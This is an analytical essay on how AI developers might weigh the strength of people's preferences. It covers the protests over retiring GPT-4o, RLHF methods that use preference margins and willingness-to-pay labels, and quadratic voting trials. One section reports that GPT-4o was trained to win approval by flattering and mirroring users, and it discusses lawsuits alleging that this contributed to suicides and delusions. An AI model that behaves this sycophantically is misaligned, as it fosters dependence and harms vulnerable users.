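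Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some groups are much more vocal than others. Suppose a campaign takes 10 units of effort and would bring its supporters 1,000 units of benefit in total. With 20 supporters, each gains 50 units, so any one of them would benefit overall even by doing all the work alone. With a million, each gains a thousandth of a unit, so nobody has a reason to start.

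Retiring GPT-4o might have made GPT-5.2 slightly better for perhaps 100 million daily users. Each had little reason to campaign for such a small improvement, so their silence is poor evidence that they had nothing to gain. People whom GPT-4o had harmed also had reasons to stay out of a hashtag campaign. Some had died, and their families went to court instead.

Olson's argument applies less well to the protesters. A hundred thousand people are too many for his account of small groups, because each of them could have left the campaigning to others. But posting takes almost no effort, and people who feel the same loss may find it rewarding to join a community. Both make a large protest easier to produce, so its size is weaker evidence of how much each person cared.

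Giving something up is better evidence of how strongly a user feels than posting online. The movement called for a mass cancellation of subscriptions on February 13, and The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion* relays a report in Wired that some Chinese users were threatening to cancel and writing to OpenAI's investors. There is no reliable public count of how many people cancelled.

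Cancellations would also have been hard to interpret, because they show that the remaining service isn't worth its price to a subscriber but not how much that subscriber has lost. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month. One subscriber values ChatGPT at $25 with GPT-4o and $15 without it, and another values it at $200 with GPT-4o and $50 without it. When the model is removed, the first subscriber cancels but loses only $5, the difference between what the old service was worth to them and what it cost. The second keeps paying despite losing $150 in value.

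People's efforts to keep the model are better evidence of how strongly they preferred it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some used OpenAI's developer service to build their own version at home. That takes time, skill and money, so it is convincing evidence of how much those people cared. We can learn little from it about people who couldn't do the same, including those who already struggled to pay $20 a month. Every attempt to measure intensity by what people will pay has this problem.

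The protest was most informative in August 2025. OpenAI had removed the choice of models, so its usage data could no longer show who preferred GPT-4o, and complaints were almost the only evidence available. The complaints were specific enough for OpenAI to check by restoring the option and seeing who used it. By January 2026, it had five months of data on paying users' choices. The renewed protest added little information about how many people wanted the model, but user counts still couldn't show how much each person would lose.

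A developer could treat the protest as poor evidence of how many people were affected but good evidence of how badly. It would then estimate the number affected from usage and ask a random sample of them what they would lose. Someone who had posted 200 times would have the same chance of being selected as someone who had never posted.

### When the product creates the attachment

Someone who strongly wants GPT-4o may not be better off with it, though the argument so far has assumed they would be. OpenAI had shown ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their preferences. The resulting model was good at winning people's approval, often by mirroring and encouraging them. If flattery produced the attachment, a developer who gives extra weight to attached users is partly measuring how well the flattery worked.

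An invented example shows how badly this could mislead. Suppose 100 devoted users each report that losing a model would do them 10 units of harm. This is accurate for 80 of them, but the model is doing 50 units of harm to each of the other 20, who haven't noticed. Based on the reports, retiring the model would do 1,000 units of harm. It would actually do 800 units of harm to the 80 users and prevent 1,000 units of harm to the other 20, for a net benefit of 200. Retirement would be the better choice if the model was harming at least 17 of the 100 users this way.

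The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, describes eight suits against OpenAI alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. In February 2026, a California judge decided to consolidate 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or had breakdowns, and at least one who had killed somebody else. The victims' lawyers and support groups claim that the model prioritized engagement over safety. Consolidating the cases didn't decide whether these allegations are true.

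The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of which involve GPT-4o. By Wu's count, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, so it would probably feature in most of the cases even if it was no more dangerous than other models.

GPT-4o's users reject the idea that they were dupes. In their press release, they describe the model as a "cognitive bridge" for neurodivergent people and argue that critics mistake an accessibility aid for an addiction. They cite a community-run survey of 604 people, in which 75% said the model had increased their connections with other people and 1% reported worse social outcomes. Among those who used it as an accessibility aid, 47% said their therapist viewed this positively, and none reported a negative view.

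Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. On a Change.org page titled *4o*, a woman with a spinal cord injury says that she had feared her mind was deteriorating, and that the model, which she calls Cleo, was helping her write again. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thinks isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot.

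The survey can't show how common such benefits are, because devoted users had the most reason to take part, and people who had come to harm and stopped using the model were unlikely to hear about it. The survey also relied on clients to report their therapists' opinions. The movement compares the reported improvement to the effect of antidepressants, but without a similar group of people who didn't use GPT-4o, nobody can know how much the survey's respondents would have improved anyway. The collected cases of delusion have the opposite bias, because people seek out a victims' group when something has gone wrong.

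How the attachment arose doesn't settle the matter either. People's feelings for their friends also come partly from the friends' warmth and encouragement, and people don't usually dismiss those feelings for that reason. A better test is whether people still endorse the attachment when they know how it arose, and whether their lives go better or worse with it. A developer could ask users about the attachment again after some time away from the model, and compare their sleep, work and contact with other people before and after. OpenAI had a chance to do this with both removals, but it hasn't published such a study.

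Asking again can give misleading answers, because a dependent person may still want the thing that harms them, and someone who has adapted to losing a real benefit may say they are fine. These answers need to be checked against outside evidence, such as clinicians' assessments. But a developer that overrules people whenever it thinks it knows better could dismiss any complaint as a symptom, as the movement accuses OpenAI of doing.

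Losing the model could also cause harm even if the attachment was unhealthy. Johnson compares the loss for some users to the end of a close relationship. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist with an AI persona named Jayce, feared that the shutdown might lead to suicides. High stakes can therefore be a reason to carry out a decision more carefully, for instance with longer notice and help for people who are struggling, even when they don't show which decision to make.

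The complaint about notice is also the one the flattery objection affects least. According to the movement, Altman had promised "plenty of advance notice" before any future retirement, and users then had 15 days' notice. Someone whose attachment came entirely from flattery would still have a fair complaint about a broken promise, as would someone who used GPT-4o only to edit spreadsheets.

### Settings as a way out

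OpenAI retired GPT-4o but tried to offer the qualities people liked in it through newer models. It says the protesters' feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more support for creative work and let users choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm.

When it works, a setting that lets users choose a tone removes the need to weigh their preferences against one another. Suppose 90 of 100 users prefer a neutral tone by 1 unit each, and 10 prefer a warm tone by 5 units each. If everyone must have the same tone, the neutral one wins by headcount (90 to 10) and by total intensity (90 to 50), and 10 people don't get the tone they prefer. With a setting, all 100 do. The developer doesn't need to know how strongly anyone feels or whether a unit means the same thing to different people.

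Offering the option costs money, so its benefit to some users must still be compared with the burden on others. In this example, the warm setting adds 50 units of benefit, so it is worth offering only if the expense reduces the 100 users' benefit by less than half a unit each on average. A setting on an existing model may be cheap. Keeping an old model running takes computing power and staff, and the people who don't use it bear part of the cost. A developer could charge the old model's users instead, but then only those who could afford the fee would have the choice.

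The option must also provide what people are asking for. The movement said users found GPT-5.1 colder and more "managed", without the connection they had felt with GPT-4o. Others evidently grew attached to GPT-5.1, since the petition *Restore legacy GPT-4o and 5.1 access for ChatGPT Plus users* asks for both models back. GPT-5.1 arrived in November 2025, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives its retirement date as March 11, 2026. If each replacement lasts only four months, users who adapt to one will soon have to adapt again.

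A developer that is unsure whether a retired model helped or harmed its users could at least preserve it, and bring it back if the evidence turned out to be favorable. Storing a model commits a developer to much less than running it. QbitAI contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which promised in November 2025 to keep the parameters of every model it had released for as long as the company exists. Anthropic also let paying users keep using Claude Opus 3 after retiring it in January 2026.

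Publishing the parameters, as the protesters asked, would be much harder to undo. Once people had copies, OpenAI could not add a safeguard for someone in crisis or withdraw a version that turned out to be harmful. The coalition that made the request in July pointed out that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous action, but none of those ratings covers emotional dependence.

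Letting users choose is also a weaker solution when their choice affects other people. A preference for a cheerful tone affects only the user, but a user whose delusion leads to violence puts others at risk. OpenAI tried to keep the choice for ordinary conversations and override it for sensitive ones by rerouting them, but some users valued GPT-4o most in those sensitive conversations. In the movement's survey, 79% of those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid said the rerouting made it harder or impossible to use.

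The developer must still pick a default, because many people never open the settings and will get whatever it chooses. It must also decide how far the warmth control should go, since some users are drawn to a tone that harms them.

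## Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer

OpenAI had to infer how much GPT-4o mattered to its users from their posts, cancellations and attempts to rebuild it. A developer can also ask raters directly how much better one answer is than another. Some developers do this, but according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they usually keep only which answer the rater preferred.

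### A margin for stronger preferences

Meta used the strength of raters' preferences in 2023, when it trained its Llama 2 language models. Raters chose the better of two answers and labeled it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta describes subtracting a margin, m, from the gap between the two answers' scores, with larger margins for stronger preferences:

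Loss = Σ log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)))

When the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, a margin of 1 raises the penalty from 0.31 to 0.69, and a margin of 3 raises it to 2.13. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart when the rater's preference was strong.

Meta compared margins of up to 1 with margins of up to 3. The smaller margins raised the reward model's overall accuracy at predicting raters' choices from 62.5% to 63.0%. The larger margins gave the highest accuracy on pairs with a significant difference (80.7%, against 79.1% without margins), but slightly lower accuracy on near-ties than using no margins. Both sets pushed scores toward two extremes, and Meta warned that the next stage of training can be sensitive to such changes.

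As the chatbot improved, raters also saw more pairs of equally good answers, so they had fewer strong preferences. According to the textbook, Meta removed the margin from Llama 3 because its benefit diminished with scale, and using preference strength has not become standard practice.

Margins also give strong preferences less extra influence than the size of the margins suggests. Suppose raters never err, most of them find X slightly better than Y, and the rest find Y significantly better. With Meta's larger margins (1 and 3), each supporter of Y has only 1.3 times as much influence on a tied score as each supporter of X, so Y needs more than 43% of the raters to win. Even an infinite margin would give a rater only twice as much influence on a tied score as no margin.

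A developer who wants strength to count for more can multiply each comparison's penalty by the reported strength. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, point out that this is like including strong preferences in the data several times. If raters who prefer Y report a strength of 3 and the others report 1, Y needs just over 25% of the raters to come out ahead.

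### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that ordinal feedback can't reliably identify the best model even when the developer has only one person to please. Their proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each model giving the better answer to one of them. The person would pick the same answers whether they cared more about the first prompt or the second, so the developer couldn't tell the two cases apart, however many comparisons they collected. Any training method would therefore produce the same model in both cases, and it would be the wrong model in one of them.

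In one illustration, model A corrects a dangerous medical error, worth 100 units of benefit, and model B improves the style of two other answers, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, although A provides 250 times as much total benefit.

They propose asking for each rater's willingness to pay, the most that the rater would happily spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. At any higher price, the rater would rather keep the money. Whitfill and Slocum chose money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, which isn't true of points on a rating scale. The reward model then learns to make the gap between two answers' scores match the stated amount, w:

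Loss = Σ (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

With only two answers, the fitted gap between them is the average of the amounts raters report, counting amounts for one answer as positive and amounts for the other as negative. This removes standard training's ceiling on intensity, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes as a discount on strong preferences. In the earlier example, 70% of raters preferred X by 1 unit and 30% preferred Y by 10. If raters report those figures as dollars, the new method puts Y ahead by 2.3 points.

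Without the ceiling, though, one person can change the result. With 100 raters in that example, a single supporter of X would put X back in front by writing $300 instead of $1.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that their method always finds the best available model if the data cover every prompt and every pair of answers. But they treat all the amounts as expressing a single set of preferences, which they interpret as the developer's, and say explicitly that they are not trying to combine different people's preferences. Their theorem therefore supports asking raters how much better an answer is, but not giving more influence to raters who name larger sums.

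### How well the price labels worked

To test the idea, Whitfill and Slocum hired five people, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, to label more than 25,000 pairs of answers. The conversations came from an Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The labelers said naming an amount lengthened each judgment by roughly 6% to 10%.

The raters did not pay the amounts they named, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that hypothetical and real payments are not very different. They also tried a measure that didn't use money, asking raters how much each improvement was worth relative to a reference improvement with a value of 1.

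Some of the differences in preference strength in the resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, are plausible. One labeler valued a full answer to a question about data structures 6.34 more than the text "#NAME?". In another pair, a labeler valued the more formal and informative of two accurate explanations of "nuclear family" only 0.13 more than the other.

The researchers compared ordinary direct preference optimization with a cardinal version that used the amounts. On pairs that neither version had trained on, the cardinal version predicted the amounts with 55.92% less squared error. Part of this improvement is unsurprising, because only the cardinal version was trained to minimize squared error on the amounts.

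In a second test, Whitfill and Slocum checked whether the amounts helped to pick the model that people preferred overall. They used pairs of models that differed on just three prompts, so that a labeler could judge the models as a whole. In 401 trials, the cardinal version favored a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the other 90% of the time, compared with 83% for the ordinary version. The two versions disagreed in 48 trials, and the cardinal version was right in 92% of these. However, they had piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which may have exaggerated the difference.

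One simulation used an existing reward model's scores as the true benefits. The cardinal version achieved 50% more benefit than the ordinary version, and did better after 2,000 training steps than the ordinary version did after 14,000. This shows how useful preference strength can be when the labels record it accurately.

The results were weaker when the researchers trained a chatbot on the human labels.

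| Measure | Ordinary version | Cardinal version |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the labeler's choice | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4's answers on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

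The cardinal version did better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on style, as its designers intended. But both versions agreed with the labelers about as often as expected by chance, and the paper reports no significance tests for these figures. The results also depended heavily on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the cardinal version agreed with the labelers 65% of the time and the ordinary version 50%, while with a stronger penalty, both agreed 34% of the time.

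It is also unclear whose preference intensity the amounts measure. The labelers stated what they would pay for answers to prompts that other people had written. A labeler who offers a large sum to correct medical advice given to a stranger is estimating what is at stake for the stranger.

### Comparing amounts from different people

Because some people name larger amounts than others, Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the amounts are. They justify this by proving that multiplying all of one person's values by the same number doesn't change which model that person prefers. But rescaling one person's values can change the total for a group.

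Suppose Anna and Ben each answer three questions with a dollar amount. A positive amount is what they would pay for answer X, and a negative amount is what they would pay for answer Y. The standard deviation is $70 for Anna's amounts and $7 for Ben's.

| Question | Anna | Ben | Total | Anna, rescaled | Ben, rescaled | Rescaled total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$30 | −$8 | +$22 | +0.43 | −1.14 | −0.71 |
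| 2 | +$50 | +$3 | +$53 | +0.71 | +0.43 | +1.14 |
| 3 | −$80 | +$5 | −$75 | −1.14 | +0.71 | −0.43 |

If the developer adds up the dollars, Anna gets her way on every question, even the first, which matters least to her and most to Ben. After rescaling, Ben wins the first question and Anna wins the third, which matters most to her. Ignoring the signs, each person's rescaled amounts add up to 2.29, so they have equal total influence, and each can only decide how to divide it among the three questions.

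Anna may state dollar amounts ten times as large as Ben's for several reasons. She may be richer. If she has $5,000 a month to spend and he has $500, an improvement for which each would give up 1% of that money is worth $50 to her and $5 to him. Or she may state her preferences more emphatically, out of habit or to get her way. Or the answers may really matter ten times as much to her.

Rescaling corrects for wealth and emphasis but, as in the 100-user example, also removes any real difference in how much people care. Without rescaling, wealthy and emphatic people have more influence. The developer can't tell from the amounts alone whether a rater who names a larger one cares more, has more money or is just more emphatic. Whitfill and Slocum avoid the problem of wealth in their proof by assuming that each dollar is worth the same, which is much easier to accept for a single developer than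 for a population of rich and poor users.

They checked whether combining five labelers' answers had distorted the data, and found that the amounts formed a single peak with few extreme values. But they had already divided each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, which removed most differences in the labelers' overall intensity.

*PEBS* (2026) offers a partial correction by estimating a separate scale and starting point for each rater, then pulling these estimates toward what is typical of the group. Such methods generally pull harder on the estimates for raters who have provided little data. In the example, dividing Anna's amounts by more than 3.75 changes the result of the first question. A statistical method can find the divisor that best predicts raters' judgments, but it can't determine how much of Anna's higher spending reflects a stronger preference.

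Asking everyone to use the same scale doesn't solve the problem either, according to *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), a paper on how people judge computer-generated text. The paper cites a proof by Boutilier that a developer can combine people's values if everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and gives them the same two numbers. For example, everyone might score dangerous medical advice 0 and a complete, correct answer 100. But this assumes that the worst outcome is equally bad for everybody, which is false when the same answer would inconvenience one person and be a disaster for another.

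For some labels, Whitfill and Slocum tried measuring every improvement against a reference improvement. Wealth no longer matters under this method, since rich and poor raters can both report that something is worth five times the reference. But the method has the same weakness, because the developer must assume that the reference is worth the same to every rater in order to add up their answers.

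### Ranking preferences by strength

In other methods, raters don't give numbers and say only which of their preferences are stronger. Chittepu and colleagues propose showing a rater two comparisons, A over B and C over D, and asking which preference is stronger. If the rater picks the first, training pushes the gap between A and B to be at least as large as the gap between C and D. They argue that people find this easier than choosing a number, and that raters who agree on the better answer often disagree about its score.

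The researchers' initial tests took preference strengths from language models' scores, so they didn't show how reliably people can judge which of two preferences is stronger. The results also depended on which pairs of preferences the researchers used. When every preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, the trained model predicted more choices correctly overall, gaining accuracy on weak preferences but losing it on strong ones. Random pairs, in which strong preferences were more often the stronger one, had the opposite effect.

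*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signs of preference strength that raters give without being asked, such as response time, since people often decide faster when they have a strong preference. But some people are quicker than others, and long answers take longer to read, so the method sorts comparisons into similar groups, such as those from one rater, and ranks them by strength only within each group. The reward model learns to score the two answers further apart in comparisons that rank higher. If a group contains just one comparison, the method is identical to standard training.

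In simulations, the method matched standard training with 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried it on MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 people compared chatbot answers and said whether each preference was slight or clear. They trained reward models using different signs of preference strength and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

| Sign of strength | Result compared with standard training |
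|---|---|
| Response time | Performed poorly |
| Stated strength, slight or clear | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Agreement among four raters | 3.0 points higher |

Response time may have failed as a measure of preference strength because MultiPref's raters also had to judge several other qualities and explain their choices, which took unrelated time. It might work better with a simpler task. Stated strength did better than random rankings, but its small gain over standard training could be due to chance.

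Agreement among raters, the most successful signal, measures how many raters prefer an answer, not how strongly they prefer it. If four raters all slightly prefer X, that counts as a stronger preference than if three prefer X and the fourth strongly prefers Y. Agreement may help predict which answer most people will prefer, but a minority's objection is counted as a sign that the preference is weak.

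Ranking within each rater's answers also can't show that one person cares more than another. If Anna and Ben each identify the question that matters most to them, the method treats those two preferences alike. Asking Anna whether her preference is stronger than Ben's wouldn't help, because she can't directly know how much he cares.

### Strength as a clue and as a claim

How strongly a rater reports preferring an answer can be a clue to which answer is better, as when a rater says that one summary is much more accurate than another. It can also be a claim to more influence, as when one user badly wants a formal tone and others slightly prefer a chatty one. Facts about the answers can't settle that disagreement, so the developer has to decide whether the first user's strong preference should count for more than the number of people who disagree.

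Recent work on margins mostly supports using strength as a clue. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several people rate each preference from 1 (slight) to 3 (strong). They set aside one rater's judgment, took the cases in which the other raters all agreed on the better answer, and checked whether the remaining rater agreed too. That rater agreed 96.4% of the time when the others' average strength was low, and every time when it was moderate or high.

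Strong ratings therefore helped predict what another person would choose, at least where the other raters already agreed. Khorasani and colleagues used margins that treat the steps between ratings as equal, but the test doesn't show that they are.

They then trained a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters and compared its answers with those of the same model after ordinary direct preference optimization, using one set of 400 prompts and another of 800. They used a separate reward model to pick the better answer.

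| Training method | Wins on 400 prompts | Wins on 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Margins | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Margins, with scores adjusted for answer length | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| The same, with a learned scale for each prompt | 68.0% | 65.3% |

The learned scale sets, for each prompt, how sharply training reacts when the gap between two answers misses its margin. Together, the two additions contributed more than the margins did. With a smaller, 1-billion-parameter model, margins alone won only about half the time, while the full method won more than 60% of the time. Like Meta's experience with Llama, this suggests that reported strength is a useful but modest source of information.

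The tests behind these gains reward a model for producing answers that a typical judge would prefer, so the gains don't show that people with stronger preferences should have more influence. A developer aiming to please a typical judge can sensibly give less weight to raters whose strong preferences don't predict anyone else's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as the textbook, describes methods that score each rater's reliability or expertise, and notes that a person may be reliable on some subjects and not on others. Even a perfect reliability score wouldn't settle whether a model should serve the average person, a particular group or each user individually, a question the survey also raises.

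Disagreement with other raters means something different when people are reporting their own interests. Suppose one rater uses a screen reader and strongly prefers answers that describe images in words, while nine sighted raters slightly prefer shorter answers. A developer who treats each rating as evidence of what the other raters want might discount the first rater's preference as noise. A developer who weights by intensity would count it more heavily, because the descriptions matter so much to that person.

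Payment can also make the two uses harder to tell apart. Whitfill and Slocum paid their labelers about $15 an hour, with bonuses for accuracy, measured by agreement. Such bonuses encourage care when raters share a standard, but they would also give the rater with the screen reader a reason to choose the shorter answer.

Raters have more reason to exaggerate when their answers affect a product they use. A hired labeler gains little by writing $300 instead of $3, but a user who wants an old model back could gain a lot and wouldn't have to pay the hypothetical sum. Collecting the money would discourage exaggeration but again favor the wealthy. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future studies try giving raters a fixed budget, so that a larger claim on one question leaves less to spend on the others.

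## Quadratic voting on how an AI should behave

A fixed budget addresses the incentive to exaggerate, which affects every kind of intensity weighting because people gain influence by saying they care more. In the earlier 70–30 example, 70 raters prefer answer X by 1 unit and 30 prefer Y by 10. Suppose the developer asks them to rate their preferences from 0 to 10 and adds up the ratings. If everyone is honest, Y wins by 300 to 70. But X's supporters lose nothing by writing 10 instead of 1, and if they all do, X wins by 700 to 300. If everyone gives the highest rating, the result is the same as a headcount, and if only some people do, the honest ones lose influence.

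A developer can remove the temptation by asking only which option people prefer and getting the weights from somewhere else, as the next section describes. Quadratic voting still lets people state how strongly they feel, but charges them credits for strong preferences. Casting n votes on a question costs n squared credits, so 1 vote costs 1 credit, 2 votes cost 4 and 3 votes cost 9. The economists Theodore Groves and John Ledyard suggested quadratic prices for collective decisions in 1977. In 2012, the economist Glen Weyl proposed selling votes at quadratic prices, according to Posner and Weyl's *Quadratic voting and the public good*.

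### Why the price is quadratic

Suppose a voter would give up u credits to see their preferred option win, and believes that each vote has a probability p of changing the result. Each extra vote is then worth p × u to them. Buying v votes costs v² credits, and at that point the cost is rising by 2v per extra vote. The voter does best by buying votes until the two amounts are equal:

p × u = 2v, so v = (p × u) / 2

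The number of votes is therefore proportional to u. If p is the same for everyone, the option with more votes also has more total benefit, measured in credits.

For example, let p be 10%. Someone who values the result at 100 credits gains 10 credits from each vote. Their first vote costs 1 credit, and the next four cost another 3, 5, 7 and 9. The sixth would cost 11, so they stop at 5 votes. Someone who values the result at 20 credits stops at 1 vote, because a second would cost 3 credits and be worth only 2. The first person cares five times as much and casts five times as many votes. If that person exaggerated by casting 8 votes, the extra 3 would cost 39 credits and be worth only 30.

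Lalley and Weyl (2018) prove in *Quadratic Voting* that only quadratic pricing works for every group of voters. If v votes cost v to the power a, the number of votes a person buys is proportional to u to the power 1/(a − 1), where u is how much the person cares about the outcome. The table compares two people, one of whom cares ten times as much as the other.

| Cost of v votes | Votes cast by the person who cares ten times as much |
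|---|---|
| v^1.5 | 100 times as many |
| v² | 10 times as many |
| v³ | 3.2 times as many |
| v^11 | 1.3 times as many |

If the price of votes is the number bought raised to some power, then as that power approaches 1, the person with the strongest preference decides everything. As it rises, everyone ends up buying one vote, which is majority rule. Powers between these extremes can still select the option with the smaller total gain. With a cubic price, 80 people who each value an option at 1 credit would beat 20 people who each value the alternative at 10, by 80 votes to 63, although the 80 would gain 80 credits in total and the 20 would gain 200. With a power of 1.5, 5 people who care ten times as much would beat 95, by 500 votes to 95, although the 5 would gain less in total.

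### What the proof assumes

The simple derivation works only if everyone has the same p, the chance they think each vote has of mattering. If 60 people value X at 10 credits and 40 people value Y at 10 credits, X provides more total benefit. But if Y's supporters think the chance is 10% and X's supporters think it is 5%, Y wins by 20 votes to 15. Each person must also have only one account and decide alone how many votes to buy. A credit must be worth roughly the same to everyone, and unspent credits must have some use, or voters would have no reason to save them.

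Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, drop the assumption about p and let voters work out p themselves. In their model, people pay v² dollars for v votes. Each voter knows how much the result is worth to them, but knows only the distribution of other voters' values. The model has an equilibrium, in which nobody would gain by buying a different number of votes. In equilibrium, p varies between voters, but in a large group it is nearly the same for almost everyone. The expected loss of benefit shrinks toward zero as the group grows, usually in proportion to 1/N for N voters.

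In equilibrium, when one side clearly has more to gain, a typical voter buys only a tiny fraction of a vote, knowing that it will hardly ever matter. With twice as many voters, each buys about half as much, so the winning margin stays roughly the same size. That margin can be small enough for one person with an extreme opposing preference to buy enough votes to overturn the result. The chance that such a person is present also falls in inverse proportion to the number of voters, so it is small in a large group, but it is the main reason the other voters buy any votes.

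Real voters may not reason this way. Lalley and Weyl cite laboratory experiments in which people's votes were roughly proportional to how much they cared, with some noise. They also cite simulations of small groups in which quadratic voting rarely lost more than a few percent of the possible benefit, while one-person-one-vote could lose nearly all of it. Still, they call political uses "far more speculative" and recommend more experiments at a smaller scale first. *Quadratic Voting*, an online reference entry with the same title as their paper, cites Goodman and Porter, who find that the method gives the best policy only under restrictive conditions.

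### Votes bought with money or with equal credits

In the original version, voters pay with money, and the organizer divides each payment among the other voters. The value u is therefore a willingness to pay, which depends on wealth as well as on how much a person cares, as it did with price labels on training data. The quadratic price reduces the advantage of wealth but doesn't remove it, because spending 100 times as much buys 10 times as many votes.

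Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos, two law professors, suggested giving each voter the same budget of credits instead. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, extended this to decisions with more than two options. Wealth then no longer matters, but the votes also mean something different. Suppose someone spends a budget of B credits on several questions and thinks a vote is equally likely to matter on each of them. Their best number of votes on question k is

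vₖ = √B × uₖ / √(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₘ²)

where m is the number of questions. Multiplying every u by ten doesn't change the result. A voter can show that one question matters to them twice as much as another, but not that they care ten times as much as somebody else about everything.

In the previous section, Anna's dollar amounts for answer X on three questions were +30, +50 and −80, and Ben's were −8, +3 and +5. With 100 credits each, Anna casts 3.0, 5.1 and −8.1 votes, and Ben casts −8.1, 3.0 and 5.1, where a minus sign means votes for answer Y. Ben's preferred answer wins on the first question and Anna's on the third, as happened when the developer divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation. An equal budget is therefore another way of rescaling, with the same benefits and drawbacks.

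Anna can no longer gain by exaggerating everything, but she may gain by misstating her priorities. If she knew how Ben would vote, she could leave the second question to him, since he also wants X there. She could then cast 8.5 votes on the first question and 5.2 on the third, and get her way on all three. Voters in a large group can't predict one another this precisely, although they may learn from polls or past results which questions are close.

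An equal budget also fails to show how strongly people feel if each person cares about only one question. They have no reason to save credits, so everyone spends the whole budget and casts the same number of votes. This would happen in the 100-user example, where each group benefits from only one of the three revisions. With 100 credits each, the users would cast 700 votes for revision A, 250 for B and 50 for C, the same proportions as in a headcount.

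The result would change if people could use their credits elsewhere. If the 25 enthusiasts were claiming 4 units of benefit for something they valued at 2, having to spend credits would remove their reason to exaggerate. B's total would drop from 100 to 50, and A would win with 70. But C would still get only 10, because the 5 people it protects believe they are losing 2 units each when they are actually losing 30, and quadratic voting can't correct people's mistakes about what is affecting them.

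### The Inclusive.AI experiment

Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, tried quadratic voting on the question of how an AI model should describe a video of a political debate. Their platform, Inclusive.AI, borrows methods from decentralized autonomous organizations, online groups whose members vote with digital tokens. The researchers recruited 114 US adults who already used generative AI and paid them $30 each. About half identified with the Democratic Party and 22% with the Republican Party.

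Participants read GPT-4's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate and said whether it was useful. They discussed it first with a chatbot, which asked questions to clarify what they wanted, and then with other participants. Several said the description missed how heated the debate was. Others wanted the model to check the candidates' claims, and one suggested highlighting false statements in red and true ones in green.

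Participants then had 48 hours to vote on four options for future models:

- Keep the current model.
- Provide more specific facts.
- Add a way for users to give feedback.
- Analyze the speakers' emotions.

The platform randomly divided participants into four groups. Two groups used weighted voting, in which each token counts as one vote, and two used quadratic voting, in which 4 tokens give 2 votes. In one group of each pair, all members had the same number of tokens, while in the other, 20% of the members held 80% of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters.

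The table gives the average share of their tokens that people put on each option, and their average rating of the voting process.

| Group | People | Current model | Specific facts | User feedback | Emotions | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 29 | 8.1% | 43.0% | 15.2% | 26.0% | 3.89 |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 30 | 11.9% | 32.7% | 21.9% | 30.8% | 4.17 |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 27 | 11.9% | 39.4% | 19.0% | 29.3% | 3.96 |
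| Weighted, 20/80 | 28 | 14.0% | 40.4% | 18.8% | 24.2% | 3.93 |

(The shares in each row add up to slightly less than 100%, which the paper doesn't explain.)

On average, every group put the most tokens on specific facts and the second most on emotions. These averages count each person's division of tokens equally, even in groups where some members had far more tokens than others, and they don't convert tokens into quadratic votes, so they aren't election results. Sharma, Potter and colleagues conclude that people with large holdings influenced the outcome, because the gap between emotions and user feedback was narrower in the 20/80 groups. But averages that ignore how many tokens people held can't show that influence, and individual choices varied so much that gaps like these could easily arise by chance.

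The clearest effect was on how people felt about the process. The researchers report that participants trusted it more, and worried less about unexpected outcomes, when the group combined quadratic voting with equal tokens. Quadratic voting raised the score by 0.48 points on average (P = 0.013), and equal tokens raised it by 0.40 (P = 0.038). The interaction was 1.15 points (P = 0.002), meaning that quadratic voting raised the score by that much more with equal tokens than with unequal ones. Since the groups were about the same size, quadratic voting appears to have raised the score by about 1 point when tokens were equal and made almost no difference when they weren't.

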